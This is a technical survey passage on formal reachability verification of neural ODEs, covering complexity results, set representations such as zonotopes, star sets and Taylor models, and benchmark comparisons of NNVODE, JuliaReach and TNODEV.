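Bournez and colleagues suggest that verifiers slow down as the integration time grows because the problem is intrinsically hard, so better tools would not remove the slowdown. The evidence for this is weak. They cite the papers on Reluplex and β-CROWN, which verify ordinary networks and so have no integration time to vary. Elsewhere they acknowledge that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

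The difficulty also depends on the number of steps. A neural ODE with a ReLU vector field and 100 Euler steps unrolls into an ordinary ReLU network 100 times as deep as the vector field's network, so it belongs in the first row of the table, in the same class as the ACAS Xu networks. The second row applies only when the number of steps is exponential in the length of the problem statement, which is far more than a classifier uses.

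The hard networks are also built by hand to stretch small differences by a factor of 4 at each shift, which a trained vector field need not do. Bournez and colleagues believe that, when the number of steps is limited, the two harder rows do not apply to networks that never increase distances, but they leave the question open.

Their neural ODE result does not cover tanh, but they have a result for ordinary tanh networks of width 6. There, the verifier only has to decide whether some output comes within δ of the target region or every output stays more than 2δ away. Even this tolerant problem is NP-complete, including for repeated networks with T in unary. Substituting a tanh network for N in the Euler argument shows that the tolerant problem is also NP-hard for tanh neural ODEs with unit steps. It is an open question whether the tolerant problem becomes harder with T in binary.

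So no tool can be fast on every neural ODE unless P = NP. But when a tool slows down on a particular trained model, the cause may be loose bounds that another tool could tighten.

### How hard is the exact solution?

Polynomial vector fields can simulate every Turing machine, as *Relating the Computational and Logical Difficulty of Solving ODEs* (Bournez and Núñez, 2026) explains. Some questions about their exact solutions are therefore undecidable when the domain is unbounded. Nobody knows whether the exact flow of a Lipschitz, piecewise-affine vector field can also simulate every Turing machine.

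A bounded time does not make the exact solution easy to compute. Kawamura (2010), in *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete*, studied equations with a single variable:

h′(t) = g(t, h(t)), h(0) = 0, for t from 0 to 1

The function g is Lipschitz in h, and a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time. Computing the solution means producing an approximation within 2⁻ⁿ for any requested n. Euler's method can do this with polynomial memory because it stores only the current state. But its error shrinks in proportion to the step length, so the number of steps grows exponentially with n. Kawamura proved that some of these solutions are PSPACE-complete, so no method can compute all of them in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE.

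The difficulty comes from computing the solution to many digits. Kawamura divides the time interval into infinitely many pieces, one for each instance of a hard problem. In the middle of each piece, the solution is positive if the answer to that instance is "yes" and zero if it is "no". The positive values are so small that telling them from zero takes many digits. Checking a safety property such as x₁ ≤ 0.06 usually takes only a few, and no finite network encodes infinitely many problems in its vector field.

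A tanh vector field has more structure than Kawamura's g. In the two-variable example, let y₁ = tanh(x₁) and y₂ = tanh(x₂). The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so the equations become

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + y₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂ − y₁
dy₁/dt = (1 − y₁²)(−x₁ + y₂)
dy₂/dt = (1 − y₂²)(−x₂ − y₁)

Every right-hand side is now a polynomial. *Computational complexity of solving polynomial differential equations over unbounded domains* (2014) gives an algorithm that solves such equations in time polynomial in the requested accuracy and the length of the solution curve, but exponential in the number of dimensions. Four dimensions are manageable, but the rewriting adds one for each tanh unit, so this bound is of little use for a large network. The algorithm also computes the solution from a single starting point, while verification has to cover a whole set of starting points.

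### Allowing a small tolerance

Exact questions can be undecidable because a value may lie exactly on a threshold. If the largest possible x₁ is exactly 0.06, computing more digits may never settle whether it exceeds 0.06. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, avoid this by relaxing the question. The user chooses a tolerance δ > 0, and for a safety property the algorithm returns one of two answers:

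- *safe*, meaning that the model cannot reach the forbidden region
- *δ-unsafe*, meaning that it can reach the region after a change of at most δ to the problem.

If both statements are true, either answer is correct. "Safe" means the original model is proven safe, while "δ-unsafe" may be a false alarm. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) calls an algorithm *delta-complete* if it always terminates with a correct answer of this kind.

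In the two-variable example, x₁ reaches at most about 0.0509 at t = 1, and the property requires it to stay at or below 0.06. Suppose δ lowers only this threshold. With δ = 0.001, the relaxed question is whether x₁ can exceed 0.059. It cannot, so the algorithm must return "safe". With δ = 0.02, the threshold drops to 0.04, which x₁ can exceed, so "δ-unsafe" is also a correct answer even though the property holds. The user can then try a smaller δ.

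*Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) proves that an algorithm exists for a broad class of systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, when both the time and the number of jumps are limited. A neural ODE is a special case with no jumps, so the relaxation makes reachability decidable for its exact flow over a bounded time, including with tanh. The relaxed problem is still hard. For linear and polynomial systems with jumps, its complexity ranges from NP-complete to a class that is probably harder. A solver called dReal implements the approach and, according to *Descriptive Control Theory*, produces proofs that a theorem prover can check.

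Some results hold without a time limit. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) shows that every true and robust reachability property has a proof. Robust means roughly that small disturbances do not make the property false. This is compatible with undecidability, because a search for a proof may run forever if the property is false or not robust.

Two kinds of system are much easier to analyze. With a linear vector field, the final state is a linear function of the starting state, so the extreme values over a box of starting states occur at its corners. In a contracting system, all solutions move closer together, so one accurate solution and a bound on the distance to it cover every nearby starting point.

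## How is a set of inputs carried through a differential equation?

Most deterministic tools move the input set forward in short time steps. At each step they compute a new set that contains every state reachable from the old one. The tools differ mainly in the shapes they use for these sets, and only some shapes record how the coordinates depend on each other. This matters in the two-variable example, where the true half-width at t = 1 is 0.0509 and a tool has to compute a bound below 0.06 to prove the property.

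### Boxes and the wrapping effect

A box stores a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. In the linear approximation, a step of length δ shrinks the square by a factor of e^(−δ) and turns it by δ radians. A new upright box around the turned square has the old half-width multiplied by

e^(−δ)(cos δ + sin δ)

The final bound depends on how often the tool draws a new box:

| Steps to reach t = 1 | Half-width of the final box |
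|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0508 |
| 2 | 0.0677 |
| 10 | 0.0910 |
| 100 | 0.0990 |

Each new box has corners that no solution reaches, and the next step includes those corners in its calculation. Shorter steps therefore make the bound worse, although they normally make a solver more accurate. With just two steps, the bound is already too loose to prove the property. In the limit of infinitely many steps, the box does not shrink at all.

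The example is a mild case because its solutions decay. Without the decay terms, the linear equation only rotates the square, which returns to its starting position after time 2π. Over the same time, boxes redrawn at very short intervals grow by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535.

### Following the bounds with a differential equation

*Mixed monotonicity* directly computes the limit of infinitely many boxes. A solution can leave a moving box only through a face. On the upper face for x₁, x₁ equals its upper bound, so the tool only needs to compute how large dx₁/dt can be there as the other coordinates vary.

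In the example this is easy. The derivative of dx₁/dt with respect to x₂ is 1 − tanh²(x₂), which is always positive, and the derivative of dx₂/dt with respect to x₁ is −(1 − tanh²(x₁)), which is always negative. The extreme rates therefore occur at known corners. With l for the lower bounds and h for the upper bounds, the box follows

dh₁/dt = −h₁ + tanh(h₂)
dh₂/dt = −h₂ − tanh(l₁)
dl₁/dt = −l₁ + tanh(l₂)
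dl₂/dt = −l₂ − tanh(h₁)

The starting box is symmetric, so both upper bounds equal some r and both lower bounds equal −r. All four equations then reduce to one:

dr/dt = −r + tanh(r), r(0) = 0.1

Since tanh(0.1) is about 0.0997, r barely changes and is about 0.0997 at t = 1. The bound is sound but almost twice the true value, so the tool returns UNKNOWN. The gap widens over time. At t = 10, the bound is about 0.097, while the true half-width is below 0.00001.

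Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, apply this idea to neural ODEs in general, including those where a derivative changes sign. The method has four steps:

1. Enclose the reachable tube in a box, using another tool. Sayed and colleagues use CORA for this in TNODEV.
2. Use interval arithmetic to bound every entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, over that box.
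3. Build a *decomposition function* g(x, x̂) that equals f(x) when x̂ = x. Each gᵢ must never decrease when a coordinate of x other than xᵢ increases, and must never increase when a coordinate of x̂ increases.
4. Solve dl/dt = g(l, h) and dh/dt = g(h, l) once, from the lower and upper corners of the input box. This system has twice as many dimensions as the neural ODE.

Step 3 has to deal with derivatives that change sign. Suppose ∂f₁/∂x₂ lies between −0.2 and 1. Then one can choose

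g₁(x, x̂) = f₁(x) + 0.2(x₂ − x̂₂)

The derivative with respect to x₂ now lies between 0 and 1.2, the derivative with respect to x̂₂ is −0.2, and the extra term is zero when x̂ = x. The resulting bound is looser, because the extra term adds 0.2 times the width of the box in x₂ to the upper bound's rate of change.

A function has many decomposition functions, and some give much tighter bounds than others. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], whose true range is [0, 1]. They write f as a difference of two increasing functions and bound it by evaluating each at the ends of the interval. The difference x − 2 max(x − 1, 0) gives the range [−2, 2], while min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1]. They also prove that no such difference can give an interval narrower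 than 2, the total distance that f rises and falls. To get tight bounds, they build a network as a difference of two increasing networks and penalise the width of the bound during training. They tested this on feedforward networks, including models that predict the next state of a dynamical system, but not on neural ODEs.

Similar embeddings already existed for control loops. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) bounds the neural controller with CROWN, a linear bound propagation method, instead of with a Jacobian.

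### Tracking only the boundary

A tool can sometimes ignore the interior of the input set and propagate only its boundary. The flow of a neural ODE is a *homeomorphism*, a continuous map whose inverse, obtained by running the equation backwards, is also continuous. It therefore maps the boundary of the input set onto the boundary of the reachable set, and the interior onto the interior.

Suppose a tool has proved that every solution starting on the boundary of the input set ends in a convex safe set. The reachable set is bounded, so any line through a final state p must cross the reachable set's boundary on both sides of p. Both crossing points are safe, and a convex set contains every point between two of its members, so p is safe too.

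*Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) brought this argument from differential equations to neural networks. It requires only that the safe set be simply connected, meaning that any closed loop inside the set can shrink to a point without leaving it. This condition is too weak in three or more dimensions. For example, a hollow ball is simply connected, but the network could map the boundary of the input set into the shell and the interior into the cavity, which is outside the safe set. Requiring the safe set to be convex rules this out.

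Wrapping also adds less error on the boundary, since each face of a box has no width in one direction. In the example, applying the embedding to each of the four edges gives a half-width of about 0.088 instead of 0.0997. Cutting each edge into five pieces, 20 in total, lowers it to 0.058, which is enough to prove the property. Proving it by cutting up the whole square takes a 6 × 6 grid, or 36 cells.

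Liang and colleagues report a larger reduction on a tanh network with two inputs and five hidden neurons, where they used 400 pieces of the boundary instead of 10,000 cells. The advantage shrinks as the dimension grows. With k pieces along each axis, a box in n dimensions has kⁿ cells, while its boundary has 2nkⁿ⁻¹ pieces. For k = 100, the boundary has 25 times fewer pieces than the box has cells in two dimensions, 10 times fewer in five, and no fewer in fifty. Using the boundary doesn't help with augmented neural ODEs, because their extra coordinates start at fixed values. This makes the input set flat in the larger space, so the whole set is boundary.

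### What the interval method gains and loses

Sayed and colleagues compared their method with CORA's zonotopes and NNV 2.0's star sets, both described below. They tested a two-dimensional spiral, run to t = 1, and a five-dimensional system with a fixed-point attractor, run to t = 2. Both vector fields use tanh. The table gives times in seconds and a tightness figure (lower is tighter). For the attractor, the tightness figure covers only the first two coordinates.

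| Method | Spiral: time | Spiral: tightness | Attractor: time | Attractor: tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, whole set | 19.64 | 1.61 | 13.22 | 1.33 |
| CORA, boundary | 70.83 | 1.15 | 109.1 | 1.18 |
| NNV 2.0 | 17.25 | 1.71 | 11.98 | 2.52 |
| Mixed monotonicity, one solve | 0.66 | 24.59 | 0.83 | 2.29 |
| Mixed monotonicity, incremental | 63.13 | 24.59 | 25.41 | 2.29 |
| Mixed monotonicity, boundary | 2.84 | 12.05 | 7.06 | 2.29 |

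A single solve was about 30 times faster than CORA on the spiral and 16 times faster on the attractor. Its bounds on the spiral were about 15 times looser than CORA's, which fits the running example, where rotation makes boxes wrap badly. On the attractor's first two coordinates, its bounds were slightly tighter than NNV 2.0's.

The incremental version stops at intermediate times and restarts from the box it has reached. On the spiral, it took almost 100 times as long and gave the same tightness. The unchanged tightness makes sense because the embedding is itself a differential equation for the box, so stopping and restarting it changes nothing unless the tool also finds tighter Jacobian bounds for each time interval. Another variant applies mixed monotonicity to the flow instead of the vector field. It halved the looseness on the spiral, to 12.14, but its looseness on the attractor reached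 33.57.

The speed comparison is uncertain because the time of 0.66 seconds may leave out the method's first step. That step requires an enclosure of the tube, and a full CORA run on these systems takes 13 to 20 seconds. Sayed and colleagues recommend the method for high-dimensional systems, but two and five dimensions are too few to test this.

### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* is a centre c plus any combination of fixed vectors, called generators, with coefficients between −1 and 1:

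x = c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with every βⱼ in [−1, 1]

The starting square is a zonotope with centre 0 and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). A linear map acts on a zonotope exactly, because the tool only has to apply it to the centre and to each generator. In the linear approximation, the generators at t = 1 are

(0.0199, −0.0310) and (0.0310, 0.0199)

These generators describe the tilted square itself. Adding the absolute values of their first coordinates gives a half-width of 0.0508, however many steps the tool takes. Rotating a zonotope causes no wrapping because its generators rotate with it.

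The actual vector field is nonlinear, so tools such as CORA *linearise* it. They pick a point x\* near the centre of the current set and write

f(x) = f(x\*) + J(x − x\*) + remainder

where J is the Jacobian at x\*. The tool bounds the remainder over the current set, usually by bounding the second derivatives of f, and treats it as an unknown disturbance that can take any value within the bound at any moment. It moves the zonotope with the linear part and then adds a set that covers everything the disturbance could do.

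In the example, linearising at zero replaces tanh(x) with x, with an error of at most 0.00033 on [−0.1, 0.1]. Over the interval from 0 to 1, a disturbance of that size can move x₁ by at most 0.00027. The total bound is therefore 0.0511, which is 0.0002 above the true value and easily proves the property.

The remainder bound must hold for every state that solutions visit during the step, but these states are not known in advance. The tool therefore picks a candidate region, uses it to compute the set, and checks that the set stays inside the region. In the example, the starting box works as the region because no solution leaves it.

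Large sets are much harder to handle because the remainder grows faster than the set does. If the starting box were ten times as wide, replacing tanh(x) with x would be wrong by up to 0.238, about 700 times as much as before. Splitting the input set into smaller pieces helps for the same reason.

Every step also adds generators. If the tool encloses the remainder's effect in a box, an n-dimensional system gains n generators per step, so the example would grow from 2 generators to 202 after 100 steps. *Order reduction* limits this growth by replacing the shortest generators with a box that encloses them. This brings back some wrapping, but only for the small generators.

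### Polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre, while a nonlinear flow can bend a square into a curved shape. A *polynomial zonotope* can follow such curves because it multiplies some generators by products of powers of shared coefficients. For example, the points (α, α²) with α in [−1, 1] form an arc of a parabola, which no zonotope can match. Ordinary generators with their own independent coefficients hold the remainders.

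Applying a polynomial to a polynomial zonotope gives another polynomial zonotope, with no approximation. A tool can therefore keep more terms of the vector field's Taylor expansion and use a remainder only for the rest. In the example, replacing tanh(x) with x − x³/3 instead of x reduces the largest error from 0.00033 to about 0.0000013.

The extra precision requires more computation. Multiplication creates many new terms, and the tool has to reduce their number again. Properties are also harder to check. On a zonotope, the largest value of x₁ is a simple sum, but on a polynomial zonotope it is the maximum of a polynomial over a box, which tools usually bound rather than compute exactly.

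NNVODE supports both kinds of zonotope for nonlinear ODE blocks through CORA. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues include versions with fixed settings and adaptive versions that select them automatically.

### Star sets and linear blocks

A *star set* has the same form as a zonotope, but arbitrary linear constraints replace the limits of −1 and 1 on the coefficients:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₚvₚ, with Cα ≤ d

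Suppose we keep only the half of the starting square where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. This half is a triangle, which no zonotope can represent because every zonotope is symmetric about its center. A star set can represent it with one extra constraint, α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0. This makes star sets suitable for ReLU layers, where splitting on the sign of a neuron's input cuts the set with a linear constraint. The tool finds the largest value of a coordinate by solving a linear program.

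Star sets can also pass through a linear ODE block exactly. If the vector field is Ax for a fixed matrix A, the solution is

x(t) = e^(At) x(0), where e^(At) = I + At + (At)²/2! + (At)³/3! + …

The matrix e^(AT) is called the *matrix exponential*, and software can compute it to high accuracy. The tool multiplies the centre c and every vector vⱼ by e^(AT) and leaves the constraints on α unchanged. A constant term in the vector field shifts every solution by the same amount, so it only moves the centre. Apart from numerical error in the matrix exponential, the result is the exact reachable set at time T.

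For the linearised example,

A = [−1 1; −1 −1] and e^A = e⁻¹ [cos 1 sin 1; −sin 1 cos 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. On the triangle, the largest x₁ at t = 1 is 0.011. A tool that first put an upright box around the triangle would be back to the full square and a bound of 0.0508.

Proving a property of the tube takes more work, because exact sets at a list of times may not contain the states reached in between. The tool has to enlarge each set to cover those states too.

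Linear dynamics allow exact analysis but limit what the model can express. A linear vector field gives a linear flow, so a linear block can only do what one linear layer does, and any nonlinearity in the model must come from the other layers. NNVODE uses star sets for linear blocks and all ordinary layers, but zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes for nonlinear blocks. When a star set reaches a nonlinear block, converting it to a zonotope can lose the constraints that made it precise.

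### Taylor models

The shapes above describe where the states are. A *Taylor model* describes how each state depends on its starting point u and the time τ since the step began, as a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error:

x(τ) ∈ p(u, τ) + I

Flow\* and JuliaReach both use this representation. To find the polynomial, they rewrite the differential equation as an integral:

x(τ) = u + ∫ f(x(s)) ds, from s = 0 to τ

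*Picard iteration* puts a trial solution into the right-hand side and takes the result as the next trial. Start the example from the constant x = u and replace tanh(x) with x. After two rounds the first coordinate is

p₁ = u₁ + τ(u₂ − u₁) − τ²u₂

This is only an approximation, so the tool still has to prove an error bound. It picks a trial interval for I and applies the integral once more to p + I (Shen and Chou, 2026, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*). If the resulting error fits inside the trial interval, the bound is valid and further rounds can tighten it. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the interval and tries again.

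Take a step of length 0.1 and a trial interval of ±0.0001. The new error has three parts:

- up to 0.000067 from the τ³ terms that the polynomial leaves out
- up to 0.00002 from the trial interval itself, which passes through the linear part of f
- up to 0.000033 from replacing tanh(x) with x.

The total is 0.00012, which does not fit in the trial interval. With a trial interval of ±0.0002, the second part doubles and the total is 0.00014, which fits. This proves the bound because the integral now maps every continuous curve within p + I to another curve within p + I. By a fixed-point theorem, the integral leaves at least one of these curves unchanged, and the only curve it leaves unchanged is the exact solution.

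The next step starts from p(u, 0.1) + I. A rotation does not inflate the polynomial, because it is still a function of the original starting point u. The interval I is not a function of u, so it wraps like any other box. Shen and Chou note that classical tools limit the growth from wrapping by changing coordinates between steps.

### How the cost grows with dimension

The table shows how many numbers a tool stores for one set in n dimensions. The zonotope has ten generators per dimension, and the last two rows are both Taylor models.

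| Representation | n = 10 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 20 | 100 |
| Zonotope | 1,010 | 25,050 |
| Taylor model, linear | 140 | 2,700 |
| Taylor model, all terms up to degree 4 | 13,670 | 17,052,850 |

Real tools drop small terms, so they rarely store the full number in the last row, but this growth is why high-degree Taylor models mostly suit small systems. Zonotopes grow much more slowly, but their remainder bound uses the second derivatives of all n components of f, which have n³ entries in total, or 125,000 for n = 50. For star sets, the amount of computation depends mainly on the constraints, because every bound requires solving a linear program.

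Shen and Chou restrict the polynomial to linear terms, plus optionally some products with time, so that storage grows with n² and the arithmetic runs efficiently on graphics processors. For neural networks, they replace Taylor arithmetic with CROWN because, they explain, linear Taylor models lose precision at every layer and higher-degree ones require too much computation. CROWN's linear bounds fit directly into a linear Taylor model, which preserves the link to the starting state. Shen and Chou report robotics experiments with up to 72 dimensions.

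Once it has an enclosure of the tube, mixed monotonicity needs only the n² Jacobian entries and the solution of one 2n-dimensional system. This is why TNODEV, which repeats the analysis on many small pieces of the input set, uses it.

### Vector fields with ReLU

Linearisation and Taylor expansion both rely on derivatives, but the slope of the ReLU function jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so it has no second derivative there from which to bound the remainder. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the vector field uses smooth activations such as tanh or sigmoid.

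A tool could still enclose the ReLU directly. On [−w, w], the function lies within w/4 of the line 0.5x + w/4, and the tool can treat the difference as a disturbance. The result is sound, but splitting the set improves it slowly, because halving the set only halves this error, whereas it cuts the linearisation error of a smooth function to about a quarter.

Mixed monotonicity avoids this difficulty because it needs only bounds on the slope, and the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) had already applied the idea to feedforward networks with any Lipschitz-continuous activation. To add a new activation, a user has to supply the function, its derivative, and the points where the derivative is smallest and largest.

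### Replacing Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials

A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at the centre of a set, but reachability analysis needs accuracy across the whole set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show that this limits how wide a set the usual methods can handle. A Taylor series converges only within the distance from its centre to the nearest singularity, which may be a complex number. The sigmoid is smooth on the real line but has singularities at ±πi, so its series around zero does not converge beyond a half-width of π (about 3.14). For tanh, the limit is π/2 (about 1.57).

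A *Chebyshev* polynomial approximation fits the function over the whole interval, and for these functions it converges at any width, although wider intervals need a higher degree. Xie and Alanwar compare the two for the sigmoid on [−4, 4], where the function itself varies by less than 1:

| Degree | Largest Taylor error | Largest Chebyshev error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
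| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

Raising the degree makes the Taylor polynomial worse, because the interval extends past the singularities. Xie and Alanwar keep the polynomial zonotopes and replace only the polynomial that approximates each activation function, along with its error bound.

For a neural ODE, the advantage of Chebyshev over Taylor polynomials depends on the range of values that enter each tanh unit. In the running example this range is ±0.1, far below the limit of 1.57, so Chebyshev polynomials would barely tighten the bounds. Large weights or wide input sets can push the range past the limit. On random layers of 16 tanh units, Taylor bounds were 1.02 times as wide as Chebyshev bounds for inputs within ±0.5, 3.1 times as wide for ±2, and 13 times as wide for ±4.

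The gains are smaller over many steps. On a pendulum and two systems with damping that varies with position, the Chebyshev version could handle starting sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor version could at degree 4. The ratio reached 1.67 for one neural controller. The ratios for some systems had been higher, at 1.33 to 1.38, before Xie and Alanwar gave the Taylor version better remainder bounds. On published benchmarks with their original starting sets, the two versions agreed to eight significant digits, and on ReLU layers the Chebyshev version did slightly worse. Much of the limitation in both versions comes from the wrapping effect, because the method stores its remainders as a box at every step.

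None of their tests uses a neural ODE. Their guarantees cover a discrete map, which for a differential equation is one step of a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. To cover the exact flow, a tool would also have to bound the solver's error at every step and enlarge the set by that bound.

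## What have the deterministic tools verified?

A deterministic tool computes a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state. NNVODE, from 2022, was the first such tool made specifically for neural ODEs. It extended *NNV* (2020), which handled feedforward networks, convolutional networks and control loops, and it later became part of NNV 2.0. The newest version, *NNV3* (2026), adds support for graph networks and video classifiers, as well as a probabilistic mode. It still supports neural ODEs, but the main published comparisons use the older versions.

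NNVODE analyzes a GNODE layer by layer, using star sets for linear ODE blocks and CORA's zonotopes for nonlinear ones. Linear blocks are so much easier to verify that a result is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of block the model contains.

### Nonlinear blocks with a few dimensions

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues measured how computation time grows with dimension on a model of a damped oscillator. Its ODE block has two state variables and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. They added zero, one or two extra dimensions and limited each method to two hours. The table shows the times in seconds.

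| Added dimensions | Zonotopes, fixed steps | Zonotopes, adaptive | Polynomial zonotopes, fixed steps | Polynomial zonotopes, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 575 | 202 | 654 |
| 1 | 146 | 4,205 | 1,574 | 3,441 |
| 2 | 441 | timed out | timed out | timed out |

Each added dimension multiplied the computation time by three or four, even for the fastest method. Adaptive polynomial zonotopes were slower and gave the smallest sets, but the differences in size were minor, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used fixed-step zonotopes for nonlinear blocks from then on.

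This block may have been linear. The published list of architectures shows no activation function for the block's layers, just as it does for the linear spiral. If the list is right, star sets could have handled the block exactly, and the table shows how slow the nonlinear methods are even on an easy problem.

NNVODE and JuliaReach were each faster on some benchmarks. On a nonlinear two-dimensional spiral run to t = 10, both usually took 40 to 50 seconds. On a five-dimensional attractor, also run to t = 10, NNVODE took 7.5 seconds and JuliaReach 28.4. On the largest model, a 12-dimensional cartpole (a cart that balances a pole) run to t = 2, NNVODE took 835 seconds and JuliaReach 36. JuliaReach also computed smaller reachable sets on every benchmark except the linear spiral. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried only three to five settings per benchmark and note that they are not experts on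 every tool, so an expert might get better times.

The tests also covered six randomly generated GNODEs, each with two tanh ODE blocks between ordinary layers. The blocks had two to five state variables. Analyzing the smallest model took between 3 and 57 seconds, and the slowest run, on a model with five variables per block, took 1,226 seconds.

All these experiments measured the time to compute reachable sets, and most did not check any property. They show which models the tool could process, but a set that takes 20 minutes to compute can still be too loose to prove anything useful.

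### Control loops

The cruise-control study does check whether a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead suddenly brakes. A network with five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each sets the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 metres at 30 metres per second.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues kept the controller and tried three models of the cars' motion. NNVODE proved all three safe, but the times differed enormously:

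- 0.86 seconds for a linear neural ODE
- 14.9 seconds for the original physical equations
- 998.7 seconds for a neural ODE with tanh units.

The tanh model probably took 67 times as long because CORA had to bound a whole network of tanh units instead of a single term for air drag, which is proportional to the square of the speed. Nonlinearity alone does not explain the difference, since the drag term makes the original equations nonlinear too. The network is also small, with four inputs and four outputs, while positions and speeds follow from the ordinary laws of motion.

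Most closed-loop benchmarks avoid this problem because their equations of motion come from physics. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2023) describes the 2023 round of the ARCH competition, in which CORA, JuliaReach and NNV worked on ten such benchmarks, including the original cruise controller, a pendulum and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Two of the three tools verified more instances than in 2022. This is progress on network controllers, but only indirect evidence about neural ODEs, because the network is in the controller and not in the vector field.

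### Image classifiers with a linear block

The largest models in the NNVODE study are six MNIST classifiers, each with one ODE block. For each perturbation size, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested robustness on 50 randomly chosen images. Perturbations are measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The table covers five of the six classifiers.

| Classifier | ODE states | Proved at 0.5/255 | Time per image | Proved at 2/255 | Time per image |
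|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 10 | 100% | 0.08 s | 98% | 0.12 s |
| Fully connected, large | 16 | 100% | 0.11 s | 96% | 0.50 s |
| Convolutional, small | 676 | 98% | 14 s | 86% | 18 s |
| Convolutional, medium | 1,690 | 100% | 177 s | 100% | 294 s |
| Convolutional, large | 2,704 | 100% | 1,064 s | 100% | 1,736 s |

The ODE block in every one of these classifiers is linear. Verifying a block with 2,704 states is therefore a smaller advance on the oscillator, where most methods failed at four, than the state counts suggest. The results do not show that any tool can verify a nonlinear block with hundreds of dimensions.

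A linear ODE block is equivalent to a single linear layer, so a developer could compute the matrix exponential once, replace the block with a fully connected layer that uses the result, and run a standard verifier for ReLU networks on the whole classifier.

The dimension also overstates how complicated the convolutional models' equations are. In these models, the block's network passes the state through a layer of only 10 neurons:

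dx/dt = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Let y = W₁x, which has 10 entries. Multiplying the equation by W₁ gives dy/dt = W₁W₂y plus a constant, so y follows its own 10-dimensional equation. The change in all 676 or more coordinates of x depends only on the 10 entries of y.

### TNODEV: splitting the input set

NNV 2.0 computes the reachable set once for each question and returns UNKNOWN if the set is too loose to give an answer. TNODEV, from June 2026, can also split the input set. If its initial simulations find no counterexample, it uses mixed monotonicity to compute a box around the reachable set. A piece of the input set is safe if its box satisfies the property. Otherwise, the tool cuts the piece in half along one dimension and analyses both halves. It returns SAFE once it has shown that every piece is safe.

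The tool can process many pieces in parallel because none depends on another. Sayed and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 iterations and two hours per run.

Much depends on which dimension the tool cuts. Plain splitting cuts the widest one. Sensitivity-guided splitting also considers how strongly each coordinate affects the vector field. It gives dimension i the score

sᵢ = rᵢ × maxₖ |∂fₖ/∂xᵢ|

where rᵢ is the half-width of the piece and the maximum covers every component of f and every state in the piece. Suppose a piece has half-widths 0.1 and 0.05, and the largest derivatives are 1 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. The scores are 0.1 and 0.25. Plain splitting cuts x₁, but sensitivity-guided splitting cuts x₂. A third rule estimates how the width of the final box changes when the piece moves slightly, which takes one extra reachability computation per dimension.

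Sayed and colleagues ran these three rules on six benchmarks, and 14 of the 18 runs ended in SAFE. All four failures used the third rule. The other two rules proved all six properties:

| Benchmark | Dimensions | Plain: iterations | Plain: time | Guided: iterations | Guided: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 31 | 6.8 s | 29 | 6.5 s |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 5 | 15.6 s | 3 | 10.8 s |
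| Attractor | 5 | 17 | 54 s | 9 | 35 s |
| Cartpole | 12 | 2,037 | 164 s | 63 | 56 s |
| Cruise control, linear | 8 | 15 | 287 s | 7 | 163 s |
| Cruise control, tanh | 8 | 41 | 1,202 s | 37 | 1,777 s |

The cartpole shows why it matters which dimension to split when there are many. Its input set is equally wide in all 12 dimensions, so plain splitting has no basis for choosing among them. Plain splitting ended with 1,019 pieces, close to the 1,024 that come from halving ten dimensions once each, while sensitivity-guided splitting needed only 32. The running time fell by a factor of about three, much less than the number of iterations did, perhaps because a long queue of pieces keeps more processors busy.

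The cartpole problem is also easier than you might expect from its dimension. Four of its variables follow the physics of the cart and pole, and the other eight are the internal states of a recurrent network controller. Each variable starts within 0.0001 of a given value. For the cartpole, the attractor and both spirals, the property concerns only the final state, so these proofs do not rule out an earlier violation. The cruise-control property covers the full five seconds. Sayed and colleagues made that benchmark's range of starting speeds ten times as wide, because the original needed no splitting.

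The linear spiral needed far more pieces than the nonlinear one, although star sets would give its exact final set without any splitting.

TNODEV's verdicts also rely on ordinary numerical solvers. The tool treats a simulated violation as conclusive. Simulation is not formally sound, so CORA's entry in the 2023 competition followed such a simulation with a reachability analysis of the same run. Mixed monotonicity gives sound bounds if the solution of the embedded system is exact, but Sayed and colleagues solve that system numerically and do not describe adding a bound on the solver's error.

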